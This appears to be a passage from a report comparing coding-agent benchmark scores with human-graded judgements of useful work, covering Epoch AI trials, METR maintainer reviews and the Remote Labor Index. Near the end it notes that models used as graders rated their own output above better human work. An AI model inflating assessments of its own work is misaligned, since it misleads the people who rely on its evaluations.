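Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Again, none of the six met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models met the lower standard for contractors on a task that involved analysing a data centre. Hong reports that Astra averaged 65% when people graded the work, 17 points below Fable. Yet the two models are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

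The statement that no model met the standard on any task makes models seem less useful than they are. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always fail the remaining ones, however much useful work they have taken over.

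The 17-point gap is large, but a small set of tasks can't measure it precisely. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over the 11 tasks in October's round, the average difference would have a 95% interval of about 17 points either way, so a 17-point gap would barely be distinguishable from chance. Epoch AI designed the tasks, set the standard and graded the work, so another employer might rank the models differently.

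### When an overall index hides a weakness in coding

Some of the mismatch between benchmark scores and useful work comes from differences among benchmarks. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, from Epoch AI, shows that Fable led 167 to 164 when only software engineering benchmarks were counted. Astra's overall lead came from areas such as mathematics, where it set a record.

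The software score would have been the better guide for choosing a coding agent. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which covers work such as billing, tax calculation and customer migration in private company code, also ranks Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. It tested eight combinations of model and scaffold, running each one eight times on each of ten tasks, for a total of 640 runs. This repetition makes the result fairly reliable for those tasks, but they are a small sample of the work companies do.

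The newer Astra shows a similar pattern. It came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields from chip design to law, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports mostly negative user feedback and says the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the launch that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

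These reports come from people who chose to comment, so they are weak evidence on their own. But they match Epoch AI's grades better than they match the index. They also describe the weakness that FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria test for and that a fully specified task can't reveal. The FrontierCode 2.0 results don't clearly confirm this weakness, though, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra came a close second.

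### Do the rankings agree?

METR's results suggest that human reviewers don't lower every model's score by the same proportion, so test scores may not be a sound basis for choosing an agent. Of the ten possible pairs among METR's five models, the tests and the maintainers ranked six in the same order and three in opposite orders, and the maintainers' scores tied for the remaining pair. Both methods ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, and neither ranked any model below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests ranked the other three, from best to worst, as GPT-5, Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the maintainers ranked them in the reverse order.

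A comparison of three models with unstable estimates is weak evidence, but other comparisons support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 swapped ranks on Senior SWE-Bench once the score included design, and Dong and colleagues saw closely ranked agents swap ranks when they only strengthened the tests. Test scores are therefore much better for separating strong models from weak or outdated ones than for choosing between the leaders, which is the choice most buyers face.

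No published study appears to correlate results on open-ended projects with benchmark scores across many models. The existing projects are poorly suited to such a study because most involved only one or two models, and each had its own budget, scaffold and amount of human help. To be useful, a study would also need to compare models released at around the same time. Models from 2024 do worse than models from 2026 on nearly everything, so mixing them would produce a high correlation between almost any two measures of ability.

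Such a study would be expensive but possible. Having 20 models each attempt ten projects once, at $1,000 a run, would cost $200,000, plus the time of experts to grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Even with 20 models, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. That would show that the two kinds of score are related, but not whether one could replace the other.

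### Whether one-off projects predict any better

Despite the problem with benchmark scores, large projects may not be better predictors of useful work, because their results depend heavily on who runs them. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026), an experienced software engineer, describes giving GPT-6 Astra a weekend to build a version of Python with different rules for variable names and a new way to run many tasks at once. Astra could organise the work however it liked, keep its own notes and start subagents. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, Ronacher judged that it had "delivered absolutely nothing of value".

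Ronacher's project turned out worse than Bun's successful conversion to Rust, which a different model carried out. The agents that converted Bun had the original program and its tests to work from, and an engineer to correct their instructions. Ronacher deliberately left the process to the model, and no existing program showed what the new language should do. Comparing the two projects suggests that supervision and a clear target matter a great deal, but it can't show how much of the difference was due to the models.

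Ronacher's account also shows that a test score doesn't measure how well a particular user can work with a model. Ronacher calls Astra incredibly impressive and has few criticisms of the model itself, but doesn't yet know how to use it for real software engineering. Another engineer with different habits might get much more from it. A company that wants to predict its own results would learn more from a few trials on its own code, with the engineers who would use the agent, than from a leaderboard or someone else's project.

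### How much human grading of fixed tasks can do

FrontierCode and Epoch AI's tests give every model the same tasks, as a test suite does, but grade the work by what an experienced person would want. The Remote Labor Index does this on a larger scale. It consists of 240 freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would find it at least as good.

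At the benchmark's release, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement comes from better scaffolds. Fable's lead over Opus, 18 of the 240 projects, is convincing, but Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 is only five projects and could easily be luck.

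The index includes architecture, animation and audio as well as web apps and data analysis, and agents may score low on the first three for reasons unrelated to code. It is therefore unfair to coding agents to compare these figures with the far higher 95.0% that the best model scored on SWE-bench Verified in June. The index is better evidence of how much freelance work agents can take over than of how well they program.

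Human grading makes fixed tasks a much better guide to quality, but it takes a lot of labor. At Cognition's rate of 40 hours per task, 50 tasks would take experienced developers 2,000 hours, though evaluators could then reuse the grading criteria for every new model. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety have to pay people to grade each new set of results. Replacing these graders with models would be cheaper but risky, since Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work.

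METR points out that open-source maintainers could also change their standards for code as agents write and review more of it. If agents do most of the maintenance too, for example, some rules meant to help human readers may matter less.

A larger gap remains between all these tests and ordinary use. In METR's review and Epoch AI's trials, an agent submits its work once and gets a grade. At a company, someone would comment on the first version and the agent would try again. An agent that writes a poor first patch but responds well to comments might be more useful than one that writes a better first patch but keeps repeating its mistakes. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, including review and revision. That would also show whether a developer needs five minutes or an afternoon to fix a patch that passes the tests but fails review.
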